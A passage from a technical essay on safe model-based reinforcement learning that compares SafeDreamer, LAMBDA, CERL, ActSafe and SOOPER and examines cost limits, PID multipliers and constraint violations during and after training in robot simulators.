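If each predicted cost is the total for four simulator steps, 250 is the right number, and using 1,000 would overestimate the episode cost by a factor of four. A nominal limit of 2 would then work like a limit of 0.5.

Under either reading, a limit of 2 excludes any sequence with a step that the cost predictor confidently labels unsafe, because that step alone adds about 1. This test is much stricter than the CMDP constraint it comes from. A robot that spends one step per episode crossing the edge of a hazard has an episode cost of 1 and satisfies the constraint. The planner would reject that crossing because it treats the 15 steps as typical of the whole episode. The same crossing would pass with a limit of 25 and $L = 250$.

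The test also doesn't count cost already incurred in the episode. A robot that has incurred no cost for 900 steps can't use up its allowance at the end, and one that has already incurred a cost of 50 faces the same threshold as before.

### Why a limit of zero freezes the planner

Suppose the cost predictor outputs 0.0005 instead of zero for every safe step. With $L = 1{,}000$, a safe sequence has a predicted episode cost of 0.5, which is within a limit of 2 but exceeds a limit of zero. Under the zero limit, every sequence fails, so the fallback takes over in every round and ranks the sequences by predicted cost alone. Among safe sequences, the differences in predicted cost are mostly noise. The robot may still move, but nothing directs it towards the goal. Huang and colleagues describe this planning as too conservative to converge.

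A limit of 2 allows an average prediction error of just under 0.002 per step, or 0.008 if $L$ is 250. The limit therefore reflects the accuracy of the cost predictor more than any judgement that two unsafe steps are acceptable. A more accurate predictor would allow a lower limit, and a less accurate one could freeze the planner even at 2.

Latyshev and colleagues criticise the constrained cross-entropy method for treating its cost estimates as exact. In their agent, SPOWL, the threshold is the average predicted cost of the policy's own suggestions, so an error that adds 0.0005 to every step raises a plan's predicted cost and the threshold equally and doesn't affect the comparison. But if all of the policy's suggestions are dangerous, the threshold will allow dangerous plans.

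### The three versions

SafeDreamer's other two versions use a Lagrange multiplier. OSRP-Lag adds the multiplier to the planner. BSRP-Lag (B for "background") replaces the planner with a trained policy.

| | OSRP | OSRP-Lag | BSRP-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of each action | Search | Search | Trained policy |
| Cost test before acting | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it maximises | Reward, among sequences that pass | Reward minus weighted cost, among sequences that pass | Reward minus weighted cost, during training |
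| Costs after the 15 steps | Ignored | Estimated by the cost critic | Estimated by the cost critic |
| What adjusts the multiplier | No multiplier | Measured cost of each real episode | Estimated cost in simulation |

OSRP-Lag keeps the test and the fallback. When enough sequences pass, it ranks them by $\hat J - \lambda \hat J_c$, where $\hat J$ and $\hat J_c$ are the predicted reward and cost, including the critics' estimates, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The cost critic affects this ranking but not the test, so a sequence that leads to high cost after step 15 gets a lower score but can still be chosen.

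Like LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag trains its policy on simulated sequences of 15 steps and adjusts the multiplier with the augmented Lagrangian, but it uses one world model where LAMBDA samples five. Huang and colleagues compare the limit with the sum of the cost estimates over the 15 simulated steps instead of their average, because this brought the policy closer to zero cost. This makes the constraint stricter and is equivalent to lowering the limit on the average from 2 to about 0.13.

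Unlike the planner, BSRP-Lag could work with a limit of zero in some tasks, though it needed more data to converge. It could probably handle a zero limit because it has no pass-or-fail test. A small constant error in the estimated cost pushes up the multiplier, but reward still influences the policy. When Huang and colleagues tried several limits in PointGoal1, lower limits brought the cost closer to zero and tended to reduce the reward.

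### The PID multiplier

OSRP-Lag updates its multiplier after every real episode, using the rule that Stooke and colleagues borrowed from control engineering. A PID controller adds up three terms: one proportional to the current error, one for its accumulated total (the integral) and one for its rate of change (the derivative). If the latest episode cost is $J_c$ and the one before it was $J_c^{\text{prev}}$, the rule is

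$$\Delta = J_c - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta), \qquad D = \max(0,\, J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}}),$$

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D D).$$

The ordinary Lagrangian method responds late because it has only the integral term. The proportional term responds as soon as an episode exceeds the limit. The derivative term responds when cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit, but not when cost is falling, so that it doesn't slow the decrease.

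SafeDreamer sets $K_P$ to 0.1 and both $K_I$ and $K_D$ to 0.01, and caps the multiplier at 0.1. With a limit of 2 and four invented episodes, the multiplier would change like this:

| Episode cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Sum | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
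| 0 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |

A single unsafe step over the limit in an episode is enough to raise the multiplier to its cap, so at first the multiplier works almost like a switch.

Later it may get stuck. Suppose the first 20 episodes each have a cost of 50. The total $I$ grows to 960, and the integral term to 9.6, far above the cap. Each episode with no cost then reduces the total by only 2. The multiplier stays at 0.1 until the total falls below 30, which takes about 465 such episodes. Control engineers call this windup. (The rule printed in the SafeDreamer paper adds $D$ to the total where Stooke and colleagues add $\Delta$, which looks like a slip. With that version the total could never fall, so the multiplier would probably end up at the cap too.)

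The code that Huang and colleagues released is consistent with this, because its instructions for testing a trained OSRP-Lag agent set the initial multiplier to 0.1. If the multiplier does spend most of training at the cap, it is in effect a fixed weight that the designers chose, which the Lagrangian method was supposed to avoid.

A weight of 0.1 is also fairly mild. A plan with an estimated cost 5 higher than another's is penalized by an extra 0.5 units of reward, so it still ranks higher if it earns 0.6 more. The cap prevents cost from dominating reward in the ranking, and the test excludes the plans with the most predicted cost.

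The evidence for the PID rule is mixed. Stooke and colleagues tested it in Safety Gym on agents without a world model. The proportional term damped the swings in cost and worked well over a wide range of settings for the integral term. The derivative term removed the overshoot. Without the proportional term, a very fast integral term also kept the cost steady, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID rule and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In its Car Goal task, the PID rule lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83.

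Neither result applies directly to a planner. When the multiplier changes, a trained policy needs more training to reach a new balance, whereas OSRP-Lag uses the new value the next time it ranks its plans. This should remove one source of delay.

### Hazards beyond the horizon

The 15 simulated actions cover 6% of an episode. OSRP checks cost only over that period, but its ranking also includes the reward critic's estimate of later rewards. It can therefore anticipate a goal beyond the horizon, but not a hazard that lies between the horizon and the goal.

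Suppose the robot is speeding towards a hazard with the goal just beyond it, and a 15-action plan would leave it at the hazard's edge, moving too fast to stop. The plan passes because it has no predicted cost, and the reward critic adds the expected reward for reaching the goal to its score. A few decisions later, the hazard comes within the planning horizon. If it's too late to brake, every plan exceeds the cost limit, and the fallback picks the one that spends the least time in the hazard. The reward critic makes this outcome more likely because it learned from a policy that ignores cost and would drive straight across the hazard.

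Huang and colleagues left the cost critic out of the test so that its errors wouldn't affect which plans pass. They acknowledge that the planner can fail when avoiding a hazard requires planning beyond its horizon, and they introduced OSRP-Lag to address this.

In PointGoal2, which has many obstacles, OSRP-Lag tended to be more conservative than OSRP. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cost critic. One reason may be that the critic also learned from the policy that ignores cost. The critic estimates what would happen if the robot stopped avoiding hazards after 15 actions, which is likely to be worse than what the planner would do.

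The planner that used the exact simulator gives the clearest evidence that a short horizon matters. It had no critics and simulated 150 sequences of 15 actions in each of six rounds. It did well in PointGoal1 but struggled to stay safe in PointButton1, where the gremlins move. Errors in a learned model can't explain this, since the planner didn't use one. Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a cost critic, though the smaller number of sequences may have contributed. For a planner like LeCun's, this suggests that even a perfect world model wouldn't be enough without a longer horizon or a good critic.

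### Search or a trained policy

Neither approach was better in every task. In PointButton1, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning helped because it let the agent predict the moving obstacles while acting.

In PointPush1, the trained policy did better than both planning versions. The best strategy is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the middle of the box and push it along quickly. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but the planning versions had difficulty finding it. Huang and colleagues say this is probably because a limited number of short sequences rarely includes such a precise manoeuvre. Training can build up a skill over many updates, whereas the planner has six rounds of sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trained policy may suit static environments that call for precision.

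In the earlier comparison, As and colleagues kept LAMBDA's world model but replaced its policy with a planner from *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). The planner uses several neural networks to estimate how uncertain its predictions are, and searches for action sequences with high reward while rejecting unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues found that it learned Safety Gym tasks with far fewer violations than the other agents they tested.

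As and colleagues believe the planner did worse than LAMBDA's policy because it failed to find the goal when the goal was out of view, whereas LAMBDA typically turned on the spot until the goal appeared. Turning earns little immediate reward, so a planner that adds up only the next 15 rewards gives it little value. A critic can learn to assign value to facing the goal, because reward tends to follow.

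This comparison replaced LAMBDA's policy with a planner and also removed the two critics the policy had learned from, so it shows that short-sighted planning does badly, but not that planning in general does. SafeDreamer's planner has a reward critic, and its success in PointButton1 suggests that the missing critics were a large part of the problem. Testing a planner with critics on LAMBDA's world model would have separated the effect of planning from the effect of removing the critics, but As and colleagues did not do this.

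## Violations during training and how to reduce them

An agent that is safe after training may have done a lot of damage while learning. This damage doesn't matter in a simulator, but it would on a physical robot. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both learn which situations are unsafe by getting into them and incurring the cost.

### LAMBDA's cost rates

As and colleagues report LAMBDA's cost rate for each of their six tasks. Multiplying it by the number of training steps gives the total number of unsafe steps:

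| Task | Cost rate | Training steps | Unsafe steps in training | Final episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.034 | 1 million | 34,000 | 11.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.043 | 1 million | 43,000 | 9.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.036 | 1 million | 36,000 | 23.1 |
| PointPush1 | 0.017 | 2 million | 34,000 | 21.4 |
| PointButton1 | 0.038 | 2 million | 76,000 | 21.7 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0.046 | 2 million | 92,000 | 11.4 |

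An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a cost rate of 0.034 means 34 unsafe steps per episode. In five of the six tasks, LAMBDA's average during training was above the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode that its final policy met. The exception is PointPush1, where LAMBDA never learned to push the box to the goal. Each step of the Point robot lasts 0.002 seconds, so the 34,000 unsafe steps in PointGoal1 amount to 68 seconds inside hazards during about half an hour of driving.

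### Fewer unsafe steps, but not a lower rate

TRPO-Lagrangian, one of the agents that As and colleagues compared with LAMBDA, has no world model. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

As and colleagues give the cost rates of these other agents only in normalised form, divided by the cost rate of PPO, which ignores cost. Since they give LAMBDA's rate in both forms, the others can be worked out. In PointGoal1, LAMBDA's normalised rate is 0.483, so PPO's rate was

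$$\rho_{\text{PPO}} = \frac{0.034}{0.483} \approx 0.0704.$$

TRPO-Lagrangian's normalised rate is 0.405, which makes its actual rate $0.405 \times 0.0704 \approx 0.0285$. Over 10 million training steps, that comes to about 285,000 unsafe steps. The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

| Task | LAMBDA's cost rate | TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate | TRPO-Lagrangian's training steps | Its unsafe steps in training |
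|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 10 million | 285,000 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 10 million | 571,000 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 10 million | 267,000 |
| PointPush1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 10 million | 173,000 |
| PointButton1 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 10 million | 281,000 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0.046 | 0.037 | 100 million | 3.7 million |

LAMBDA took between 4 and 40 times fewer unsafe steps than TRPO-Lagrangian, but almost all of this reduction comes from shorter training. Its cost rate was clearly lower only in PointGoal2 and was higher in four tasks, so a larger share of LAMBDA's training steps was usually unsafe.

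The totals depend on how long the other agents trained. The main text of the LAMBDA paper can be read as recording every agent's results after 1 or 2 million steps, but a caption in the appendix gives 10 million for the other agents, and 100 million in DoggoGoal1. The caption is probably right, because it matches the procedure of Ray and colleagues, which the paper follows. If the rates came from the first million steps, TRPO-Lagrangian would have taken only 28,500 unsafe steps in PointGoal1, fewer than LAMBDA.

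The comparison also assumes that TRPO-Lagrangian needed its full training. Stopping early in PointGoal1 could have avoided most of its 285,000 violations, though at its average rate it would have passed LAMBDA's total after about 1.2 million steps. The resulting agent would probably have been no safer than LAMBDA and much worse at the task, since even after all 10 million steps TRPO-Lagrangian earned only about half of LAMBDA's reward.

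LAMBDA's cost in PointGoal1 averaged 34 per episode over training but ended at 11.2, so its unsafe steps must have been concentrated early. If it had reached 11.2 by the halfway point, the first half would have averaged 57, not far below PPO's 70. This fits LAMBDA's multiplier, which gives cost almost no weight at first.

As and colleagues leave safety during learning as an open question. They suggest telling the agent in advance which states incur cost. It might then learn a safe policy from simulated experience alone and never violate the constraint in the real world.

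### Was SafeDreamer safe from the start?

Huang and colleagues write that SafeDreamer behaves safely from the beginning of training. They plot its cost throughout training, using five runs for each task, but give no cost rates in the text or tables.

SafeDreamer probably did not keep to its limit of 2 from the first step, which would have meant at most about 4,000 unsafe steps in 2 million training steps. It fills its store of experience with the actions of a random policy before it learns anything, and at that stage it has no trained cost predictor to test plans with. The multiplier in OSRP-Lag also starts at zero. Huang and colleagues rank equally good agents by how fast they get from an "initially unsafe policy" to one that meets the limit.

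SafeDreamer also took time to reduce violations in other simulators. In Car-Racing, where the car incurs a cost whenever a wheel skids, the version with a trained policy got close to zero cost within 200,000 steps. In FormulaOne, a more complex racetrack that the agent sees through a camera, it took 1.5 million steps. Even at 5 unsafe steps per 1,000, that would mean 7,500 unsafe steps.

In a separate comparison, however, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag version generally did worse than LAMBDA on both safety and reward. As and colleagues trained both agents on Safety Gym tasks with camera images while testing ActSafe, a later agent. The result isn't decisive, because As and colleagues helped create both LAMBDA and ActSafe, and they followed LAMBDA's experimental setup. They also didn't test either of SafeDreamer's planning versions, and Huang and colleagues had given their agent a rear camera.

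SafeDreamer may well become safe earlier than the agents it was compared with. Its planning versions in particular can reject a dangerous plan as soon as the cost predictor detects the danger, without waiting for a policy to be retrained. But SafeDreamer can't literally be safe "from the beginning", because the cost predictor first has to learn from unsafe steps.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

A cost rate counts unsafe steps regardless of how they are grouped, so it can treat one long stay in a forbidden area the same as many brief crossings of its edge. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to this because they consider the long stay more harmful. They also consider it less useful for learning, because an agent that keeps to the edge finds out where the boundary is.

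Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They calculate it like this:

1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest value in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates.
3. Average these values over a third of the training, so that a calm ending can't hide a dangerous start.
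4. To focus on the worst behaviour, include only the batches with the highest values, such as the top 10%.

For a batch of episodes $D$, the value from step 2 is

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},$$

where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. In an episode of 50 steps, a run of 8 unsafe steps gives 0.16, while a run of 3 gives 0.06, even if both episodes have the same total cost. Dividing by the length matters in tasks where an episode can end early. In one such task, where a one-legged robot hops along under a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than a rival early in training, partly because its episodes were shorter. Its EMCC was higher.

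Eckel and colleagues tested five agents, all without world models. These are the results for four of them in PointGoal1, using the worst 10% of batches:

| Agent | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| WCSAC | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

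SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored past experience, and WCSAC is a version that constrains the average cost of the worst episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian have nearly the same cost rate, but in the last third of training, the longest runs in their worst batches averaged about 390 steps for TRPO-Lagrangian and about 100 for SAC-Lagrangian. CPO took far fewer unsafe steps than SAC-Lagrangian, but its longest runs were about twice as long.

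Part of this difference probably comes from how EMCC is measured. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch here, while the two SAC-based agents collected one. Even if two agents behave identically, the worst of ten episodes is likely to be worse than a single episode, so EMCC makes the agent with larger batches look more dangerous.

Another comparison by Eckel and colleagues is more convincing because this bias works against its conclusion. In a small navigation task they designed, the agent earns reward for approaching the centre of a circular forbidden area, and the best safe route goes through a corridor on the far side. CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 (10 consecutive unsafe steps in a 50-step episode) and WCSAC's was 0.50 (25 steps). WCSAC had longer runs of unsafe steps even though it collected only one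 episode per batch and CPO collected ten.

EMCC can be misleading on its own. In the harder versions of the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight across the forbidden area. Because this is the shortest route, each run of unsafe steps was short, and the agent had the lowest EMCC in the later parts of training. But its final policy still incurred a cost of about 9 per episode, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

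Whether long runs of unsafe steps are worse also depends on the kind of harm. Staying in a patch of heat for 100 steps may ruin a robot that could survive 100 brief exposures, but knocking into fragile vases 100 separate times could easily be worse than leaning against one vase for 100 steps. The 34,000 unsafe steps that LAMBDA took in PointGoal1 could have come in long runs or brief contacts, and its cost rate doesn't distinguish between them.

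### CERL: starting inside the limit

CERL (Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning) keeps LAMBDA's general approach, with a world model learned from camera images and a pessimistic estimate of the cost. As and colleagues made two main changes. They estimate the model's uncertainty by training several separate networks instead of using SWAG, and they replace the Lagrange multiplier with the log barrier, which gives cost more weight as it approaches the limit.

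Even with the barrier, a large update could carry the policy from well inside the limit to well outside it. CERL's optimiser therefore also makes smaller updates where a larger one might cross the limit.

In theory, the optimiser can keep every successive policy within the limit. This requires a first policy that is already within it, smooth dynamics (a small change in the action has only a small effect on what follows) and gradient estimates that are correct on average. According to As and colleagues, these conditions are hard to check and a theoretical guarantee is practically impossible in general, so the evidence for CERL's safety during training comes from its experiments.

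One experiment compared CERL, LAMBDA and CPO over 5 million training steps on three Safety Gym tasks, using the Point robot and more obstacles than usual. After each round of training, the policy was frozen and its cost was measured over ten episodes. Only CERL stayed under the cost limit of 25 throughout. LAMBDA and CPO each took about 1.5 million steps to get below it. CERL also had a lower accumulated cost, and its final reward was about as good as LAMBDA's, except in the Goal task, where LAMBDA did slightly better.

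This is a large improvement, but CERL could still have taken unsafe steps. An agent that averages just under 25 unsafe steps per episode can take almost 125,000 over 5 million steps of training without ever breaching the limit. As and colleagues acknowledge that many real applications need constraints on individual states.

An untrained agent can start within the limit, probably because the robot begins each episode clear of obstacles and an untrained policy doesn't take it anywhere in particular. The danger comes once the agent learns to head for the goal. LAMBDA learns this while its weight on cost is still close to zero, whereas CERL has a barrier in place from the start. A robot that starts among hazards, or that falls over without skilled control, would not have this advantage.

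### ActSafe: exploring in order to know what is safe

An agent that avoids everything uncertain can get stuck. Suppose the only route to a high-reward goal passes through a part of the room where the world model's predictions of the robot's movement are uncertain. A pessimistic cost estimate rules the route out, so the agent never gathers the data that would show the route is safe.

ActSafe deals with this by separating exploration from the task. It first explores without regard to reward, choosing policies that lead to the states and actions where the world model is most uncertain, but only from those that meet the limit under the pessimistic estimate. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies meet the limit under that estimate, and ActSafe can explore further. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward among the policies it now classes as safe.

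Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of exploration. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, a well-calibrated model, smooth dynamics and Gaussian noise.

The ActSafe paper also proves that its algorithm eventually gets close to the best policy it can reach safely, but the bound on how many episodes of exploration this takes is very loose. The bound grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound is useless for planning how long to train.

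The proof applies most directly to Gaussian processes, statistical models that calculate the uncertainty of their predictions but are hard to scale to camera images. ActSafe used this kind of model in the pendulum problem and explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. On the same problem, As and colleagues also tested OPAX, an algorithm that explores uncertain states without a safety constraint. OPAX covered the possible states about as well but crossed the safety boundary.

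For camera images, As and colleagues implemented ActSafe with an ensemble of neural networks and CERL's barrier method. A randomly initialized network contains no information about what is dangerous, and they consider it impractical to ensure safety with one unless the agent has other prior knowledge. They therefore gave every agent in the comparison a warm-up of 200,000 steps to collect data without a safety penalty. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO in all of the Safety Gym tasks, while earning slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three tasks made harder by removing the rewards for progress, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once.

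Yarden As and colleagues compare the warm-up to collecting data under human supervision in a controlled setting. The comparison is reasonable, but the supervised robot could still damage itself or its surroundings. If it took unsafe steps at LAMBDA's average rate in PointGoal1, it would take 6,800 during the warm-up.

### Filters and backup policies

One way to reduce violations is to train a safer policy. Another is to add a safety filter, which hands control to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. A filter can protect even an agent whose own policy does not account for safety.

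Policies trained under a constraint often fail to meet strict safety requirements while they are still learning. To address this, CASE, the method in *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters* (Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues, 2025), trains such a policy with a world model and adds a filter that uses planning to provide the backup. The stated aim is only to reduce violations, and Agha and colleagues report fewer of them during learning than with other recent methods that train constrained policies in a world model.

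Like SafeDreamer's planner, the filter can use an improved world model at the next decision. But it won't intervene if the model doesn't predict the danger.

A common worry is that filters ruin exploration. The ActSafe paper (As et al.) points out that a filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad, since nothing ensures that the actions it allows are useful for learning the task. Experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) suggest that this need not happen. Policies trained with a filter on Safety-Gymnasium's Car robot ended up with as much reward as the policies they were compared with, and sometimes more.

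One of the two filters in those experiments simulates what would happen if the backup policy took over after the proposed action. It is provably valid in the chosen tasks because a stopped car is safe, so the filter only has to ensure that the car can always stop in time. The assumption that stopping is safe comes from prior knowledge about the environment, and it would be false in the Button task, where a gremlin can run into a stationary robot.

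Without such a safe state, the filter can learn which situations to avoid. *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learns both its filter and its policy from a world model that estimates its own uncertainty. The filter steers the agent away from predicted failures and from regions where the model is very uncertain, so it becomes less restrictive as the model improves. In a cart-and-pole task and a simulated walking robot, the agent still failed sometimes, but only about one-hundredth as often as earlier methods.

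### Falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, a method developed by Wendl and colleagues, has the strongest combination of proof and physical evidence. It starts with a cautious policy that can already do the task, though not very well. This prior policy might come from a simulator or recorded data. SOOPER then learns a better policy and keeps the cautious one as a backup.

It carries out the new policy's action only if

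$$c_{<t} + \bar Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the episode's cost so far and $\bar Q_c$ is the pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, leaving out the lower weight on later costs. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 18, SOOPER allows an action whose estimate is 5, since the total is 23. If the estimate is 8, the total is 26, and the backup policy takes over.

Wendl and colleagues make the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the world model is uncertain, so they don't have to search for the worst plausible model. In practice, they measure uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree.

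The new policy trains in the world model, where dangerous actions do no harm. Whenever it reaches a point where the backup policy would take over, the simulation ends, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup if it can earn more by staying safe itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration at the same time, so SOOPER does not need ActSafe's separate exploration phase.

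Under its assumptions, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. One demanding assumption is that, from every state, the backup policy incurs no more cost than the best policy that meets the constraint. A backup policy that meets the limit only from the usual starting positions isn't enough, because the new policy might take the robot somewhere the backup policy would never go, such as the edge of a hazard at high speed.

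Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. They recorded the highest cost during training, a stricter test than averaging over the whole run. SOOPER was the only method that met the cost limit in every task. The other methods started from the same prior policy, so the difference came from how they used it. SOOPER also met the limit in a task with camera images, and in PointGoal1 with a prior policy trained on recorded data.

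The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, making 60 decisions a second despite delays in its controls and in the motion-capture measurements. The prior policy came from a physics simulator that didn't match the real car exactly. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the prior policy and met the cost limit throughout learning.

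This is good evidence that a world model can support safe learning outside a simulator. However, the task was narrow. The obstacles were known and a motion-capture system measured the car's position, which avoided most of the problems of recognising hazards from camera images. The car could also have hit tyres while staying within the limit. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states as future work, along with learning without resets to a new starting position after each episode.

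### The price of knowing what is safe

The newer methods reduce violations partly by relying on knowledge that LAMBDA doesn't have, and acquiring that knowledge may itself involve violations. SOOPER's prior policy in PointGoal1 used 2 million steps of recorded data, twice as many steps as LAMBDA's entire training in that task. If a physical robot had collected that data, any unsafe steps in it should count toward the total number of violations, because leaving them out would make the method look safer than the whole process was.

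A simulator avoids this problem because crashes in it are harmless. The race car experiment shows that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the prior policy is cautious enough to allow for differences between the simulator and reality. Starting in a simulator is probably the most practical approach for robots with well-understood physics. It is harder to see where a safe starting policy would come from in an environment that nobody can simulate.

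*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make worst-case planning more practical. It requires a policy to satisfy the constraints in every model in a finite set of sampled dynamics models, and it limits uncertainty directly instead of using an exploration bonus. Like LAMBDA's five models, the sampled models can all fail to predict the same danger.

Telling the agent in advance which states are unsafe, as the LAMBDA paper suggests, would remove one reason for violations. LeCun's hard-wired guardrail costs would do this too. But ActSafe's theory assumes the cost function is known and still requires a safe starting policy, because the agent doesn't yet know which actions lead to unsafe states. For example, a robot with a perfect definition of a collision can still crash while learning how long it takes to brake.

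## Violations after training

Someone who trains a robot in a simulator before deploying it can ignore most violations during training. The important measure is how often the finished policy still acts unsafely.

### Within the limit, but not free of unsafe steps

LAMBDA's final policies averaged from 9.1 unsafe steps per episode in PointGoal2 to 23.1 in CarGoal1, with a mean of 16.3 over the six tasks. Every average was under the limit of 25 that As and colleagues set, but between 0.9% and 2.3% of the robot's steps were still unsafe, depending on the task.

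No other agent in the comparison met the limit in all six tasks. PPO-Lagrangian met it in four and TRPO-Lagrangian in three. CPO exceeded it in every task, with an excess between 13% and 64% as large as that of PPO, which ignores cost.

These comparisons use a normalised cost, which is easy to misread:

$$\bar J_c = \frac{\max(0,\; \hat J_c - d)}{\max(10^{-6},\; \hat J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}.$$

An agent scores zero on this measure if its average cost is at or below the limit $d$. LAMBDA scores zero in all six tasks, even though it averages 16.3 unsafe steps per episode.

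Training also put little pressure on LAMBDA to reduce its costs below the limit of 25, because its multiplier falls whenever the estimated cost drops below that limit. Its final costs therefore partly reflect the choice of limit. Finding out how safe such an agent can get would require training it with a lower limit.

### Near zero on five tasks

Huang and colleagues trained SafeDreamer with a cost limit of 2, using camera images for 2 million steps in five of LAMBDA's six tasks, all but the one with the four-legged Doggo robot. They report that BSRP-Lag, the version with a trained policy, earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. In PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, the agent it extends, which ignores cost. Huang and colleagues describe the final cost as nearly zero and believe SafeDreamer was the first agent to achieve this in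 Safety-Gymnasium from images alone.

Three of the other agents they tested also use a model:

- Safe SLAC learns a latent state from images and trains a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, but does not plan. Its cost stopped falling at a level that Huang and colleagues blame on its inaccurate world model.
- MBPPO-Lag trains a PPO policy on data simulated by eight neural networks, using numerical readings. Its reward stopped rising once its cost was fairly low.
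- MPC:sim is the planner with the true simulator, which struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles of PointButton1.

The 94.3% figure depends on how Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA. They had to lower its limit from 25 to 2 for a fair comparison. LAMBDA's published costs in the same five tasks average 17.3, but an agent allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode wasn't trained to avoid them all, so comparing those costs with SafeDreamer's would mostly measure the difference between the two limits.

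However, they kept LAMBDA's original initial multiplier and penalty settings, which As and colleagues recommend tuning first for a new safety task, and a limit of 2 is arguably a new task. They did hold each action for four simulator steps instead of two, which they found helped both agents. Some of the 94.3% may therefore come from comparing an agent its designers had tuned for a limit of 2 with one whose settings were chosen for a limit of 25.

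The percentage also isn't enough to work out SafeDreamer's actual cost, which depends on LAMBDA's. A reduction of 94.3% would leave SafeDreamer with a cost of 0.11 if LAMBDA had just met the limit of 2, or 1.0 if LAMBDA had stayed at 17.3. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Huang and colleagues averaged normalised costs over the tasks in three ways and don't specify which average the percentage refers to. Both are low, so the claim that SafeDreamer's cost was small is better supported than the claim about how far it beat LAMBDA.

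### Racing and driving

Huang and colleagues also tested BSRP-Lag in three driving simulators and give the costs as numbers:

| Simulator | What incurs cost | SafeDreamer's cost | Comparison agent's cost | SafeDreamer's performance | Comparison agent's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | A skidding wheel | 0.04 | 580.1 (DreamerV3) | Reward 763.1 | Reward 775.1 |
| FormulaOne | Hitting barriers or track fences | 0.43 | 56.36 (DreamerV3) | Reward 25.3 | Reward 32.2 |
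| MetaDrive | A collision or leaving the road | 2.2 | 14.1 (PPO with reward shaping) | Arrived in 100% of trips | Arrived in 72% of trips |

In Car-Racing, SafeDreamer eliminated almost all skidding, and its reward was less than 2% below DreamerV3's. In FormulaOne, the gap in reward was about 21%.

The MetaDrive result is less reassuring because SafeDreamer still averaged 2.2 unsafe steps per trip, meaning steps in which it hit something or drove off the road. It did reach its destination in all ten test trips, and it had learned to stop when traffic ahead was dense and continue once it thinned out. But Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same road, changing only the positions of the other vehicles, so the result doesn't show how SafeDreamer would drive on a different road.

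An average cost of 0.43 could also come from unsafe steps spread over many episodes or concentrated in a few, and Huang and colleagues don't report the share of episodes with no unsafe steps.

### What 50 test episodes can establish

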